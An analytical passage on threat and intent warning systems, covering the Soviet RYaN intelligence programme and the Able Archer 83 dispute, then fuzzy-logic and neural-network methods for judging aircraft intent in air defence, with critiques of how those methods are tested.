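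RYaN also lacked a method for combining its indicators. The American warning program of 1983 had at least specified how many reports, of what kind and within how many days, would activate an indicator. Benjamin Fischer, in Schaefer and colleagues, found no sign that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked or weighted their indicators, or set a total that would trigger a warning. This was a serious gap, because a long list of indicators produces alarms by chance. If each of the 226 covered indicators had a one in twenty chance of appearing in an ordinary month, about eleven would appear every month with no attack in preparation.

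Some of the signs the Stasi proposed adding in 1986 were almost certain to appear. Travel between West Germany and West Berlin would count as a sign if it increased or if it was restricted. Western intelligence stations could raise suspicion by expanding or cutting back their work, or by trying to keep to their normal routine when other events made more activity likely. A sharp change in either direction can be informative if analysts know what is normal, and the Stasi set up a situation room to keep track of that. But if more, less and unchanged activity all count as signs of tension, no observation can reassure the analysts.

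Fischer also noticed that some indicators, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle in large numbers, reflected how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared for war. AI/ENCOA had a similar weakness, since American experts supplied its Soviet commander's outlook.

The catalogue had good entries too. The National Security Archive thought that watching missile depots and the movements of people who made nuclear decisions might have shown whether an attack was near. Nate Jones, another contributor to Schaefer and colleagues, found the full catalogue more rational than the short version known earlier. Its compilers identified two aircraft from which an American president could have commanded a nuclear war. But such entries were the hardest to observe, whereas anyone could read about a blood drive in a newspaper and report it.

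### How demand produced its own evidence

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was also spying for Britain, called RYaN a vicious circle. Moscow required its officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more.

The board gives examples from the London station. In March 1984 its chief ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The story came from a British newspaper, but the station sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for over three years. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow praised that report as especially interesting.

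None of the London political officers who worked on RYaN thought an attack was close, though their reports implied that it was. Two of them told the station chief that Moscow was mistaken, and that the station might be partly to blame because it had sent alarmist material to satisfy Moscow's demands. The officers knew the country and had good reasons for their judgement, but it did not reach the people who were concluding otherwise. KGB field reports customarily left out the specific source, so an analyst in Moscow could not see that the Greenham Common story came from a newspaper. By contrast, a user of the American program of 1983 could have pointed at an indicator and seen the reports behind it.

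A loop like this makes weak evidence look strong because Moscow may count reports as independent when they have a common cause. Suppose ten stations each report a blood drive, and an analyst thinks each report favours an attack over peace by 1.5 to one. If the reports were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to one. But blood drives are common in peacetime, and all ten stations reported one because Moscow had told them to look. The reports were about as likely with an attack in preparation as without one, so the correct combined ratio is close to one to one, however many stations report.

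The requirement to report every two weeks could have slowed the loop, because a steady run of reports with nothing in them would have been evidence of peace. Some evidence suggests that this happened. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, said that RYaN amounted to regular reports that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Monthly KGB summaries also survive from 1986 to 1989, and the one covering Able Archer 87, a NATO exercise, noted that the alliance had only simulated the switch from peace to war. But those years were calmer, and nobody has published the summary for November 1983. The detailed evidence for the loop comes from London, largely through Gordievsky, where the KGB station often sent its fortnightly reports only after Moscow reminded it. The account of the loop is convincing for that station, but how strongly the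 loop operated elsewhere is uncertain.

### Doubts inside the two services

Senior officers saw some of these problems. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recorded its August 1984 talks in Berlin with Lev Shapkin, deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate, in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984). Shapkin warned that the services must not be deceived by the large number of Western military measures and the indicators that hinted at them. He said clear-headedness about RYaN was mandatory.

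Shapkin's reasoning was better than the list of indicators it produced. About a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might need few visible preparations and could leave most of the listed indicators unchanged. He therefore wanted the list to include only steps an attacker could not skip. The absence of such a step would be strong evidence that no attack was coming, whereas the absence of a blood drive means nothing. He also recommended concentrating on learning of the political decision itself and obtaining the documents for an attack, and using the indicators where that was impossible.

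The services did not follow this advice for long, if at all. In 1986 the Stasi was still collecting as many indicators as it could. It had only begun to plan a shorter list of "key indicators", and it proposed an annual supplement to the full list.

An attachment to Wolf's note described a new KGB unit for RYaN, with 50 of the 300 posts that the KGB had set aside for the work. One section would keep assessing whether developments "actually constitute a crisis or not". Somebody in the KGB had therefore seen the need for an independent check, but the KGB was only now creating a section to carry it out, more than three years after RYaN began. Jones, in Schaefer and colleagues, may be right that the talks show both men feared false warnings could lead the Soviet Union to strike first. However, the note records no discussion of a Soviet first strike, and the passage about checking for a crisis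 describes the unit's duties.

Wolf was blunter in his 1997 memoir. He called the work "a burdensome waste of time" and wrote that his Soviet partners had become obsessed with the danger of a missile attack, but said he could not question his orders. By then he had reason to distance himself from the project. His service had built an elaborate warning system of its own, so his private doubts made little practical difference.

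### How much the model mattered

The evidence that the model existed is stronger than the evidence that anyone acted on it. The board said it could not tell how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo's thinking. It found no evidence that the KGB had tied the model to a military plan, or that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on its results. The report includes a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40, but the words just before it are blacked out, so readers cannot know who made the claim or how reliable the board thought it was.

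The timing offers some support for the view that the model had influence. Fischer, relying on a 1995 newspaper article, reports that the KGB used the program in early 1981 to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Andropov gave his speeches within months of that estimate. According to a 1988 American intelligence estimate, the model's results may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. But Fischer considered the origins of the alert unclear and suggested another cause. American ships and aircraft had been probing the edges of Soviet territory, partly to unsettle Soviet commanders, which gave the KGB direct evidence of hostility in addition to the model's score.

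Events in 1984 suggest that the model did not strongly influence Soviet policy. The score that year was only five points above the danger line. If the score had governed policy, Soviet leaders should have become more alarmed, or at least more cautious about negotiating. Instead they agreed in November to return to arms control talks, and by early 1985, according to the board, the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. Changes in the leadership and a failed campaign against new American missiles in Europe explain this better than the model does.

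The East German files also suggest that Soviet computing was weak. Shapkin told Wolf's officers that, in Soviet experience, computer projects might never be carried out unless their designers settled the logic, software and compatibility from the start. Two years later, the Stasi still listed working out how to use computers for early warning as a future task. But these remarks concern the processing of incoming reports, and a service that struggled with that could still have run a large weighted sum. Sources also disagree about who owned such a model. Gordievsky described one with numbers and relative weights at the Ministry of Defence, while the board placed VRYAN in the KGB. There may have been two models, or one that the sources described differently.

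It is unclear whether the reports from abroad went into the model. The board wrote that innocuous items like the blood drive ended up in "the data base", but did not specify which one. If the board meant the model's 40,000 elements, poor field reports could have shifted the score. But a blood drive has little bearing on national power, and it is hard to see what weight the specialists would have given it.

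### The dispute over Able Archer 83

The argument about how much RYaN mattered centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise was annual, but the 1983 version used a new message format and simulated a rise through the alliance's stages of alert. Six weeks earlier, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. In its February directive, the KGB had warned that the West might disguise an attack as an exercise.

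The board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried. It cited more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, a halt to other flying from 4 to 10 November, and helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Documents published by the National Security Archive support this conclusion. A February 1984 article in a Soviet general staff journal, confidential at the time, said that the NATO exercises had been difficult to distinguish from real preparations for an attack. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit and others went on combat alert. American estimates of 1984 had dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. Public speeches may well have been partly that, but a confidential journal article is harder to explain as propaganda.

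In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles disputed this account. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, he argued that the exercise could not have caused the alert in East Germany and Poland because the alert began and ended before 7 November. The board, however, put the end of the alert at about 11 November. It also described preparations from 20 October, which could have been a response to advance knowledge of the exercise. The government has withheld the passages that might settle the matter.

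Other evidence also favours the sceptics. Gordievsky is the only source for a telegram that supposedly warned KGB stations of an alert at American bases during the exercise, and he was unsure whether Moscow sent it on 8 or 9 November. RYaN was less developed than the war-scare account implies. Stasi notes (1983) from a month before the exercise record Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of KGB foreign intelligence, telling Wolf's side that the KGB had not yet made any central decisions about RYaN. Systematic East German collection began only in 1985. Gordievsky thought the effort was winding down by mid-1984, but the East German files show that it was expanding. Fischer, whose 1997 study concluded that the scare was real, later wrote in Schaefer and colleagues that he and others had been mesmerised by Gordievsky's material. He now thought the Soviets were nervous, but not "to the point of shaking in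 their boots".

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The National Security Archive argues that there was a war scare, but it also states that no evidence shows a Soviet launch was imminent. A sceptic can accept that Soviet leaders feared an attack within a few years and still deny that they expected one the week of Able Archer. The evidence for the general fear is good because it includes secret speeches as well as public ones, but the evidence that Able Archer itself brought the superpowers close to war is much weaker.

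A limited Soviet alert could still have been dangerous if NATO had responded with its own. Leonard Perroots, the chief intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their readiness and recommended that American forces not raise theirs. The board called this decision fortunate but uninformed, because nobody had told him that the Soviet leadership might fear an attack. An American alert would have given KGB officers real military preparations to report.

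## Fuzzy logic for judging hostile intent in air defence

An air-defence crew may have only a few minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft means to attack. Programs can help through threat evaluation, which Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms*, describe as giving each detected target a value based on its inferred capability and intent to damage what the defenders protect. The defenders use these values to assign their weapons. Because each value combines capability and intent, either can make it high.

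Many designers calculate the value with fuzzy logic. The conditions of its rules can be partly true, so a small change in a measurement normally changes the result only a little, without the jumps seen in AI/ENCOA.

### From radar track to threat score

Nguyen, Phung and colleagues describe each step of such a program in *A Target Threat Assessment Method for Application in Air Defense* (2023). It has six inputs: the aircraft's distance from the protected site, its altitude, its speed, how close its present course will bring it to the site, the angle between that course and the direct line to the site, and the time left until it reaches its closest point.

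The program first converts each measurement into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high", using curves called membership functions. These curves can overlap, so a distance of 60 kilometres might be both "low" and "medium" to degree 0.5.

The program then applies nine rules written from expert knowledge. Under one rule, the threat is high if the aircraft is close, low and fast, and is heading for the site with little time left. The program sets the rule's strength to the degree of truth of its least true condition, then multiplies it by the designers' confidence in the rule, which is 1, 0.5 or 0.1.

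When several rules reach the same conclusion, the program combines their strengths. Two strengths a and b give a + b − ab, so 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.6. This leaves one strength each for low, medium and high threat. Each of these conclusions has its own curve on a scale from 0 to 1. The program cuts each curve off at the height of its conclusion's strength, and the centre of gravity of the remaining shape is the threat score.

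### A score that falls as the aircraft approaches

A hypothetical program has two rules. The dive rule gives a score of 100 if an aircraft is fast, near and descending. The level-flight rule gives 50 if it is near and not descending. The program averages the two scores, weighted by the strengths of the rules, and sounds an alarm if the result is above 70.

Suppose an aircraft is fast to degree 0.7, near to degree 0.4 and descending to degree 0.2. The dive rule has a strength of 0.2, the smallest of the three degrees. "Not descending" is true to degree 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the level-flight rule has a strength of 0.4. The score is:

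(0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 50) ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 66.7

If the aircraft descends more steeply, so that "descending" rises to 0.4, both rules have a strength of 0.4. The score becomes 75 and the alarm sounds, as the designer would want. But if the aircraft comes closer instead, so that "near" rises to 0.6, the score falls to 62.5. The closer aircraft is rated less threatening, which no designer would intend.

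The table shows the same aircraft as it flies closer, with its speed and descent unchanged. "Near" again falls in a straight line from 1 at 20 kilometres to 0 at 100.

| Distance | "Near" | Dive rule | Level-flight rule | Score | Score with a third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 75.0 | 16.7 |
| 76 km | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 70.0 | 29.2 |
| 68 km | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
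| 52 km | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 62.5 | 41.7 |
| 36 km | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 60.0 | 50.0 |

The alarm sounds when the aircraft comes within 100 kilometres and stops at 76 kilometres. The slight descent keeps the dive rule's strength at 0.2, while the level-flight rule grows stronger and pulls the average towards 50. Some programs multiply the degrees instead of taking the smallest. Here, multiplication would stop the score from falling, but distance would then have no effect, because "near" is a factor in both rules and cancels out.

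A third rule fixes this by giving a score of 0 if the aircraft is not near. The last column shows that the score then rises throughout the aircraft's approach. But all the scores are much lower, so the designer must also choose a new alarm line.

The first row shows another weakness. At 90 kilometres the aircraft barely meets either rule, yet it scores 75. Averaging divides by the total strength of the rules, so two weak matches can produce as high a score as two strong ones.

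This may have happened in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, who gave ten simulated aircraft scores from 0.213 to 0.783. The highest score went to an aircraft 57 kilometres away that was flying straight at the site and would arrive in about three and a half minutes. No other aircraft was on an exactly direct course, so the ranking is plausible. But only three of the nine rules give a high threat. Two of them require low altitude, and this aircraft was the highest of the ten, at 9,500 metres. The third requires a long distance, but only one aircraft was closer, and the designers gave that rule a confidence of 0.1. Unless 9,500 metres counts as low or 57 kilometres as far on their curves, the top score rests on weak matches.

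The test software displays the scores on a digital map. An officer who sees only a score of 0.783 cannot tell whether the rules fit the aircraft well, but could if the display also gave the total strength of the rules. In the invented example, that total is 0.25 at 90 kilometres and 1.0 at 36 kilometres.

### What smooth curves and readable rules are worth

Nguyen and colleagues claim two main advantages for their method: the score changes gradually where categories meet, and officers can help write the rules because the reasoning resembles their own. Both claims are sound, within limits. An officer can read all nine rules in a minute and object to any of them. One rule rates an aircraft as a low threat if it is close, low, slow and heading straight for the site. That description would fit many attack drones, and an officer who had faced them would probably ask for a change, although the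 designers gave this rule a confidence of only 0.1.

The dive rule and the level-flight rule are each sensible, and the fault in how they combine appears only when someone moves an aircraft along a path and watches the score. A reviewer therefore needs to test the program as well as read its rules. An alarm line at 70 also brings back a sharp threshold, since a score of 69.9 triggers no alarm and 70.1 does.

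The rules also become harder to read as inputs are added. Six inputs with three levels each allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and nine rules cover only nine of them. In *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, Das (2019) counts 1,215 possible rules for his air-defence program. He writes only a small set and the program interpolates the rest, so no expert has judged most of the situations it scores. In *Adaptive fuzzy based threat evaluation method for air and missile defense systems*, Tuncer and Cirpan note that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of variables. They also find that tuning the rules by hand is slow and that the tuned rules adapt poorly to new circumstances.

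### Where the judgement of intent comes from

The inputs of Nguyen and colleagues describe an aircraft's movement, which shows whether it could soon reach the site. The program treats a direct course as a sign that the pilot wants to. The top-ranked aircraft in their test was flying at 261 metres a second at 9,500 metres, close to an airliner's cruising speed and altitude. An airliner whose route happened to cross the site would get the same score, because none of the inputs concerns the aircraft's identity or type.

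Das includes intention directly, as an input. His program must be given the aircraft's mission, such as strike, escort or surveillance, before it can score the threat, so something else must already have made the hardest judgement. The degrees for these missions also depend on a "conflict level", which the user sets between 0 for peace and 1 for full-scale war. This lets a crew use political intelligence that radar cannot supply. But a commander who expects an attack can also set a high level and then take the resulting scores as confirmation, much as Moscow did with the reports it had demanded from its KGB stations.

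*A Dynamic Threat Assessment Method for Multi-Target Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also takes as input a set of probabilities for a drone's intention. These probabilities help to set the weights on the drone's capability, opportunity and intention, so the quality of the threat ranking depends partly on how they were produced.

Weighting can also give intent almost no influence on a ranking of targets. Sahni and Das (2026), in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, rank targets on six factors and derive the weights from the output of a fuzzy system. Intent receives 0.85 per cent of the total weight and angle of attack 38 per cent, so a change from surveillance to strike would hardly affect the ranking.

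### A degree of truth is not a probability

When a radar places an aircraft at 68 kilometres, the crew knows the distance. Calling the aircraft "near to degree 0.4" describes how well the word "near" fits that distance, and involves no chance. *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier* (Mei, 2013) distinguishes membership, which measures fuzziness, from probability, which usually measures randomness.

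Mei acknowledges that some researchers dispute how separate fuzzy membership and probability are. On one view, a degree of membership is a conditional probability. "Near to degree 0.4" could mean that 40 per cent of officers would call an aircraft near if they knew it was 68 kilometres away. This reading is coherent, and it lets designers draw the curves by asking officers instead of guessing. But the result is the probability that an officer would use the word, not the probability of an attack.

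The final score does not give the probability that an aircraft will attack. Suppose two bases use the same program. In a year of peace, 1,000 aircraft score above 70 at one base and none attacks. During a war, 20 aircraft score above 70 at the other and 15 attack. The probability of attack for aircraft scoring above 70 is zero at the first base and 75 per cent at the second, because the base rates of attack differ and the rules do not account for them.

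A Bayesian network, the main alternative, calculates the probability of an attack by starting with an estimate of how likely one was beforehand and adjusting it as signs arrive. Das prefers fuzzy logic partly because such prior probabilities are not always available. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, but a crew deciding whether to fire still needs some idea of how likely an attack is. Fuzzy scores are better suited to ranking. A crew that already knows ten aircraft are hostile can use them to choose which to engage first without knowing any probabilities.

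Designers sometimes confuse degrees of truth with probabilities. Volkov, Stadnichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Proposals for the implementation of a decision support system*, describe degrees of truth as "probabilistic assessments". In the program by Bhutia and colleagues, the confusion could affect the output. The program first estimates the type of aircraft. It then adds up its belief that the target is a bomber, a fighter or a missile, and uses the sum as the degree to which the threat is high. But an aircraft is either a fighter or it is not, so the sum measures uncertainty about the type.

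The same program sometimes cannot distinguish a bomber from an airliner, because the two have similar speeds and radar reflections. It then assigns belief to "bomber or airliner" and counts that belief as medium threat, although the aircraft is either very dangerous or harmless. The crew would be better off if the program reported that it could not identify the aircraft, so that someone could check the flight schedules or call the pilot.

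### What the published tests measured

Most published tests check whether a program agrees with the rules or people that shaped it. Bhutia and colleagues, for example, report 93 per cent accuracy in classifying intent. They labelled a simulated aircraft as attacking when it was closing on the defender's aircraft and pointing at it, then combined this with the aircraft's type to label it hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The classifier's inputs included how often the aircraft met those same conditions during each second, so the test measured how well the program could recover its makers' definition of hostility. Accuracy fell to 81 per cent when they added random noise at 0.5 times the scale of the inputs, and to 75 per cent at 0.7 times. They did not model deception, so the test does not show how the program would treat an attacker who flies past and turns in late.

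Das found that a fast, very lethal group of aircraft close to the site ranked above a slower missile far away. His rules already required this, so the result shows that the software follows them. Sahni and Das compared their ranking method with the fuzzy system that had supplied its data, and judged the agreement satisfactory. But in their sample, the fuzzy rules rate a close, fast, low-flying fighter on a strike mission as a high threat and a miscellaneous target on surveillance as a low one, while the new method ranks the fighter eighth of nine and the surveillance target sixth.

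Volkov and colleagues report that their system assessed threats with 90 to 95 per cent accuracy in three simulated scenarios. These figures are weak evidence of its accuracy, because they based the table of results on an earlier paper by other researchers and call for trials in real deployments.

Savage, Chen and colleagues (2000) measured errors more usefully in *Fuzzy classification algorithm as applied to signal discrimination*, on the simpler task of telling targets from other objects in naval missile defence. Their classifier missed fewer than 1 per cent of targets and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of the other objects. If 10 of 200 objects were targets, it would catch nearly all ten and raise about 25 false alarms. The balance between the two errors depended on the choice of membership functions, so a commander should have a say in that choice and in how many false alarms to accept for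 each target caught.

Tuncer and Cirpan used a survey of air-defence operators both to build their system and to test it. Agreement with operators is a reasonable test of whether a program has captured their practice, but that practice may be wrong. Operators rarely learn what the pilot of an aircraft that turned away intended, so even long experience may not have corrected their mistakes. If they share a false belief, such as that any fast, descending aircraft is attacking, a program that copies it will score better than one that doesn't. Neural networks trained on expert labels have the same problem.

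Johansson's 2010 thesis, *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems*, notes that armed forces already use many programs for threat evaluation and weapon allocation, although it is unclear how to measure their performance. The testbed that Johansson and Falkman proposed in 2008 compares algorithms by whether the defended assets survive a simulated attack. Measuring an outcome is better than relying on expert opinion, but the simulation's designers still decide how the attackers behave. Survival also leaves out the harm done to innocent aircraft. By that measure alone, the crew of the American cruiser that shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 in 1988 would have had a perfect result, since their ship survived. A program that rated every approaching aircraft as a grave threat would score worse only if the defenders ran short of missiles.

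## Neural networks that label the intentions of aircraft

A fuzzy program works only if its designers can specify how altitude, speed and course together indicate a threat. Since the late 2010s, many researchers have tried to avoid that step by training neural networks on labelled flights. These networks classify what an aircraft is trying to do, whereas a fuzzy program scores how dangerous it is.

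In *Attention-TCN-BiGRU*, Teng, Song and Guo (2021) of China's Air Force Engineering University present a typical network for defending military buildings near a shore. The network labels an aircraft with one of seven intentions: attack, penetration (slipping past the defences behind hills or the curve of the earth), surveillance (passive watching), reconnaissance (active searching), feint (a limited attack meant to mislead the defender), retreat and electronic jamming. All seven are things an enemy does, so the network has no correct label for an airliner, and another system must rule out civilian aircraft first.

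### From radar readings to a label

The input is a grid of 144 numbers, with twelve features recorded at each of twelve successive moments. A single moment can mislead, because an aircraft at 5,000 metres may be climbing away or starting a dive. The features include the aircraft's speed, altitude, acceleration, heading, bearing, distance, the strength of its radar reflection, and whether its radars are on. They also include public opinion, which Teng, Song and Guo grade from 1 to 9, drawing on governments, armed forces, the media and others. The program rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, so that an altitude in thousands of metres does not outweigh a radar status that can only be on or off.

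The grid then passes through the three layers that give the network its name. The attention layer multiplies each feature by a weight. Training raises the weights of the features that best separate the intentions, and in the finished network distance, altitude, speed and heading had the highest weights. An officer could read these weights, but they describe each intention in general and do not show why the network labelled one aircraft's intention a feint.

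The temporal convolutional network (TCN) detects short patterns by sliding filters along the twelve moments. Each filter combines four readings into one number. Training might tune a filter to react when an aircraft loses height while turning towards the site, for example. The filters in the second half of the layer skip every other moment, so their four readings span seven moments, which lets them detect slower changes.

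The bidirectional gated recurrent unit, or BiGRU, condenses the sequence into a summary. It works through the moments in order and updates a set of stored numbers by this rule:

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate value

The candidate comes mainly from the current moment. The network also calculates z, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to replace. With an old value of 0.2, a candidate of 0.8 and z at 0.25, the new value is 0.35. A small z keeps a trace of an earlier event, such as a radar switching on, through several uneventful moments. One copy of the unit runs forwards through the readings and another runs backwards, so the summary of each moment also draws on what came later. The "future information" that Teng, Song and Guo describe is the later readings within the same twelve, so the network cannot give a label until it has all of them.

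The final step turns the summary into seven positive numbers that add up to one, and the program reports the label with the largest number. The numbers add up to one even when the aircraft's behavior fits none of the labels.

### High scores and a persistent mistake

Teng, Song and Guo took 10,500 samples from Air Combat Maneuvering Instrumentation, a system that records practice air battles, and experts in air warfare revised the labels. They trained the network on 8,400 samples and tested it on 2,100, with each intention equally common. Accuracy was about 94 per cent and peaked at 94.6. Recall was 98.7 per cent for retreats and 88.7 per cent for feints, so the network missed about 4 of 300 retreats and 34 of 300 feints. It most often confused feints with attacks, and sometimes mistook reconnaissance for surveillance.

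In *KGTLIR*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), working at the same university, combined a neural network with a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts about the target's type, sensors and movement. The graph produces its own probabilities for the same seven intentions. They reported that the combined model was 98.48 per cent accurate on 2,112 test samples from a combat simulator, or about 32 errors. The neural network alone reached 97.82 per cent. It recognised every retreat, since a retreating aircraft steadily gets further away. It still confused some attacks and feints, which Cao and colleagues attribute to pilots on a feint trying to fly like attackers.

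They reduced such errors by giving some training samples more weight than others, which cut the neural network's mistakes from about 75 to 46. They call the weights misclassification costs, but the weights depend on how many samples each intention has and how well the network is scoring, not on the harm a mistake would do. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although defenders who take an attack for a feint may lose the site, while the opposite mistake may waste only a few missiles.

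The published scores are probably a little too high because Cao and colleagues used the same test samples to compare possible settings, such as how fast the network learns, and to report the final accuracy. The effect is likely to be a percentage point or two, so it does not undermine the main result on the simulator's own data.

### Learning to agree with the labeller

As with many tests of fuzzy programs, a high score here means agreement with the labels, whatever their source. *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* (Teng, Song and colleagues, 2021), a related study of close combat between drones, had too many samples to label by hand, so a computer generated the labels from rules and experts corrected the ambiguous ones. The network's predictions matched 90.5 per cent of the labels in the test.

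That result makes it unclear why the defenders need the network. If the rules use only the readings that the network receives, the defenders could run the rules themselves, reproduce every label that the experts did not correct, and give an officer readable reasons for each one. The network adds something if much of the knowledge is in the experts' corrections, or if the rules used facts that radar cannot supply, such as the simulated pilot's orders.

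In *KGTLIR* the simulator set an intention for each aircraft, and experts then revised it. Revision can correct the label when a simulated aircraft did not fly as ordered, but it also shifts the label from the aircraft's orders towards what an expert would conclude from watching it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on experience, that some intentions are too similar to separate strictly, and that little real combat data exists.

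The high scores for feints also mean that the simulated pilots' feints must have differed visibly from their attacks. If the two had looked identical throughout the twelve moments, a program could only have guessed between them. With seven equally common intentions, a program that guessed between these two and recognised the other five perfectly would have an accuracy of 6/7, or 85.7 per cent. Teng, Song and Guo's network scored well above that. A pilot who knew what the difference was could remove at least some of it.

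The predictions in this work also cover only a very short time. Teng and colleagues added a module that forecasts the aircraft's next reading, half a second ahead, and accuracy stayed at 89.7 per cent. When they forecast two readings ahead, accuracy fell to about 70 per cent. The network recognises a manoeuvre already under way, and the forecast gives a crew an extra half-second.

### Flights from unfamiliar scripts

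None of these scores measures how well a network would handle an enemy who flies in a new way. Teng and colleagues cut each flight into overlapping samples of twelve moments, with neighbouring samples sharing eleven, and their paper does not mention reserving whole flights for testing. If parts of one flight were in both the training and test data, the network was tested on near-copies of what it was trained on.

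Chen and colleagues designed the AeroIntent test of October 2026 to prevent this by keeping whole flight scripts out of training. They ran each of the 22 scripts with every payload, from nothing to a missile, so a network cannot score well by linking missiles with an intention to strike. For each of the five intentions, they tested networks on the 45 flights of one unseen script. They repeated this three times with a new random choice of scripts.

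The most accurate radar-only network in that test, an adapted version of Attention-TCN-BiGRU, scored 67.85 per cent. It recognised 134 of 135 reconnaissance flights but only 4 of 135 probes. Chen and colleagues' own network, AeroMIR, scored 71.56 per cent. It also receives a camera image, the location of the site and a written definition of each intention. It recognised 33 probes but only 97 reconnaissance flights. Each network's accuracy varied by about five points between rounds, more than the gap between them, so AeroMIR's lead on accuracy is uncertain. A general image-and-text model with no training on the flights scored 20 per cent, no better than guessing among five labels.

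The probes were so hard to label partly because the data set contains only three probe scripts. One was reserved for the test and another for choosing the best version of each network, so the networks learned what a probe is from a single script. They saw it 45 times, but only the landscape, the drone and the payload changed. An air force that has met an enemy tactic only once is in a similar position.

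Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the radar record. The table gives their results as macro-F1. For each intention, F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R), and macro-F1 is the average over the five intentions. Accuracy can stay high when a network ignores one intention, but macro-F1 falls. A recall of 2.96 per cent for probes, for example, limits their F1 to about 6 per cent, even if every probe label is correct.

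| Radar record available | Attention-TCN-BiGRU, adapted | AeroMIR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole flight | 62.05 | 69.84 |
| Whole flight with a 40 per cent gap | 53.20 | 59.50 |
| First quarter | 47.32 | 44.42 |
| First half | 52.82 | 58.54 |
| First three quarters | 57.09 | 66.97 |

Both networks lose about ten points to the radar gap. AeroMIR kept its camera images throughout, so the test does not cover a radar failure when fog or darkness also blinds the cameras. Both networks do far worse when given only the first quarter of a flight, when a defender would most like an answer, although still much better than guessing. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the networks on partial flights, and doing so might recover some of the loss. Some of it is unavoidable, however, because their definition of a probe includes a drone that approaches and then retreats, and until the drone turns back its flight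 may contain nothing to distinguish it from a strike.

The unfamiliar manoeuvres cannot be assumed to explain the whole drop from 94.6 per cent in 2021 to 67.85 per cent, because the two tests differ in many other ways.

| | Test by Teng, Song and Guo | Test by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Aircraft attacking buildings near a shore | Drones near a building |
| Training examples | 8,400 | 576 |
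| Intentions to choose from | 7 | 5 |
| Features per moment | 12 | 6 |
| Moments per example | 12 | 30 |
| Source of the labels | Experts' revisions | Objective of the script |
| Test manoeuvres | No stated separation from training | From scripts absent from training |

The adapted network received only position and velocity, without the original's radar reflections and radar switches, and had a fifteenth of the training data. Chen and colleagues report no score for the same network on AeroIntent flights from familiar scripts, which would be needed to measure the effect of unfamiliar manoeuvres alone.

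Comparing networks within each test is safer, and it supports the same conclusion. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty*, reported 98.25 per cent for their network on their own data, against 85.80 per cent for a plain gated recurrent unit. In the AeroIntent test, an adapted version of their network scored 49.78 per cent and a plain unit scored 60.00. The adaptation may have harmed it. Still, the design led by twelve points on its makers' data and trailed by ten on someone else's, so a buyer learns little from a ranking on the makers' own data. Even on that data, the network's accuracy fell to 86.51 per cent with 40 per cent of the readings missing and to 45.60 per cent with 70 per cent missing.

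One proposed remedy for distribution shift is to reweight the training samples. *A Novel Air Target Intention Recognition Method Based on Sample Reweighting* (2024) criticises earlier networks for assuming that test data resemble training data, and uses weights to remove chance links between features that matter and features that do not. For example, if 90 of 100 training attacks but only 10 of 100 reconnaissance flights happened in cloud, a network may learn that cloud means attack. Counting each clear-sky attack and each reconnaissance flight in cloud nine times makes cloud equally common with both intentions, so the network gains nothing by relying on it.

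The paper reports that the method beat some existing ones in an air combat scenario. But weights can only increase the influence of flights already in the training set, so they could not have added a second kind of probe to AeroIntent, and they cannot add a tactic that the enemy has not yet used.

### Flying to fool the network

Distribution shift can happen by accident, but an enemy can also cause it on purpose. All the tests above use flights recorded or scripted in advance, so no pilot was reacting to the network.

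Some of the inputs are easy for an attacker to fake. According to Teng, Song and Guo, aircraft usually keep their air-to-air radar on in combat and both their air-to-air and marine radars on during reconnaissance. An attacker can therefore look more like a reconnaissance aircraft by turning on its marine radar. Distance is harder to fake, because an aircraft that means to drop bombs must eventually come close. But a pilot can launch a long-range missile from where a reconnaissance aircraft might fly. The network's weights reflect how well each feature separated the intentions in training, when nobody was trying to fake the features.

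The network is also predictable, since the same readings always produce the same label. An enemy with a stolen copy, or with a similar network trained on similar data, could try out manoeuvres in a simulator until the network labelled an attack "reconnaissance". Fletcher saw the same danger in the theft of her Red estimator's rules. An enemy could search for a network's mistakes this way even though the network has no readable rules to steal.

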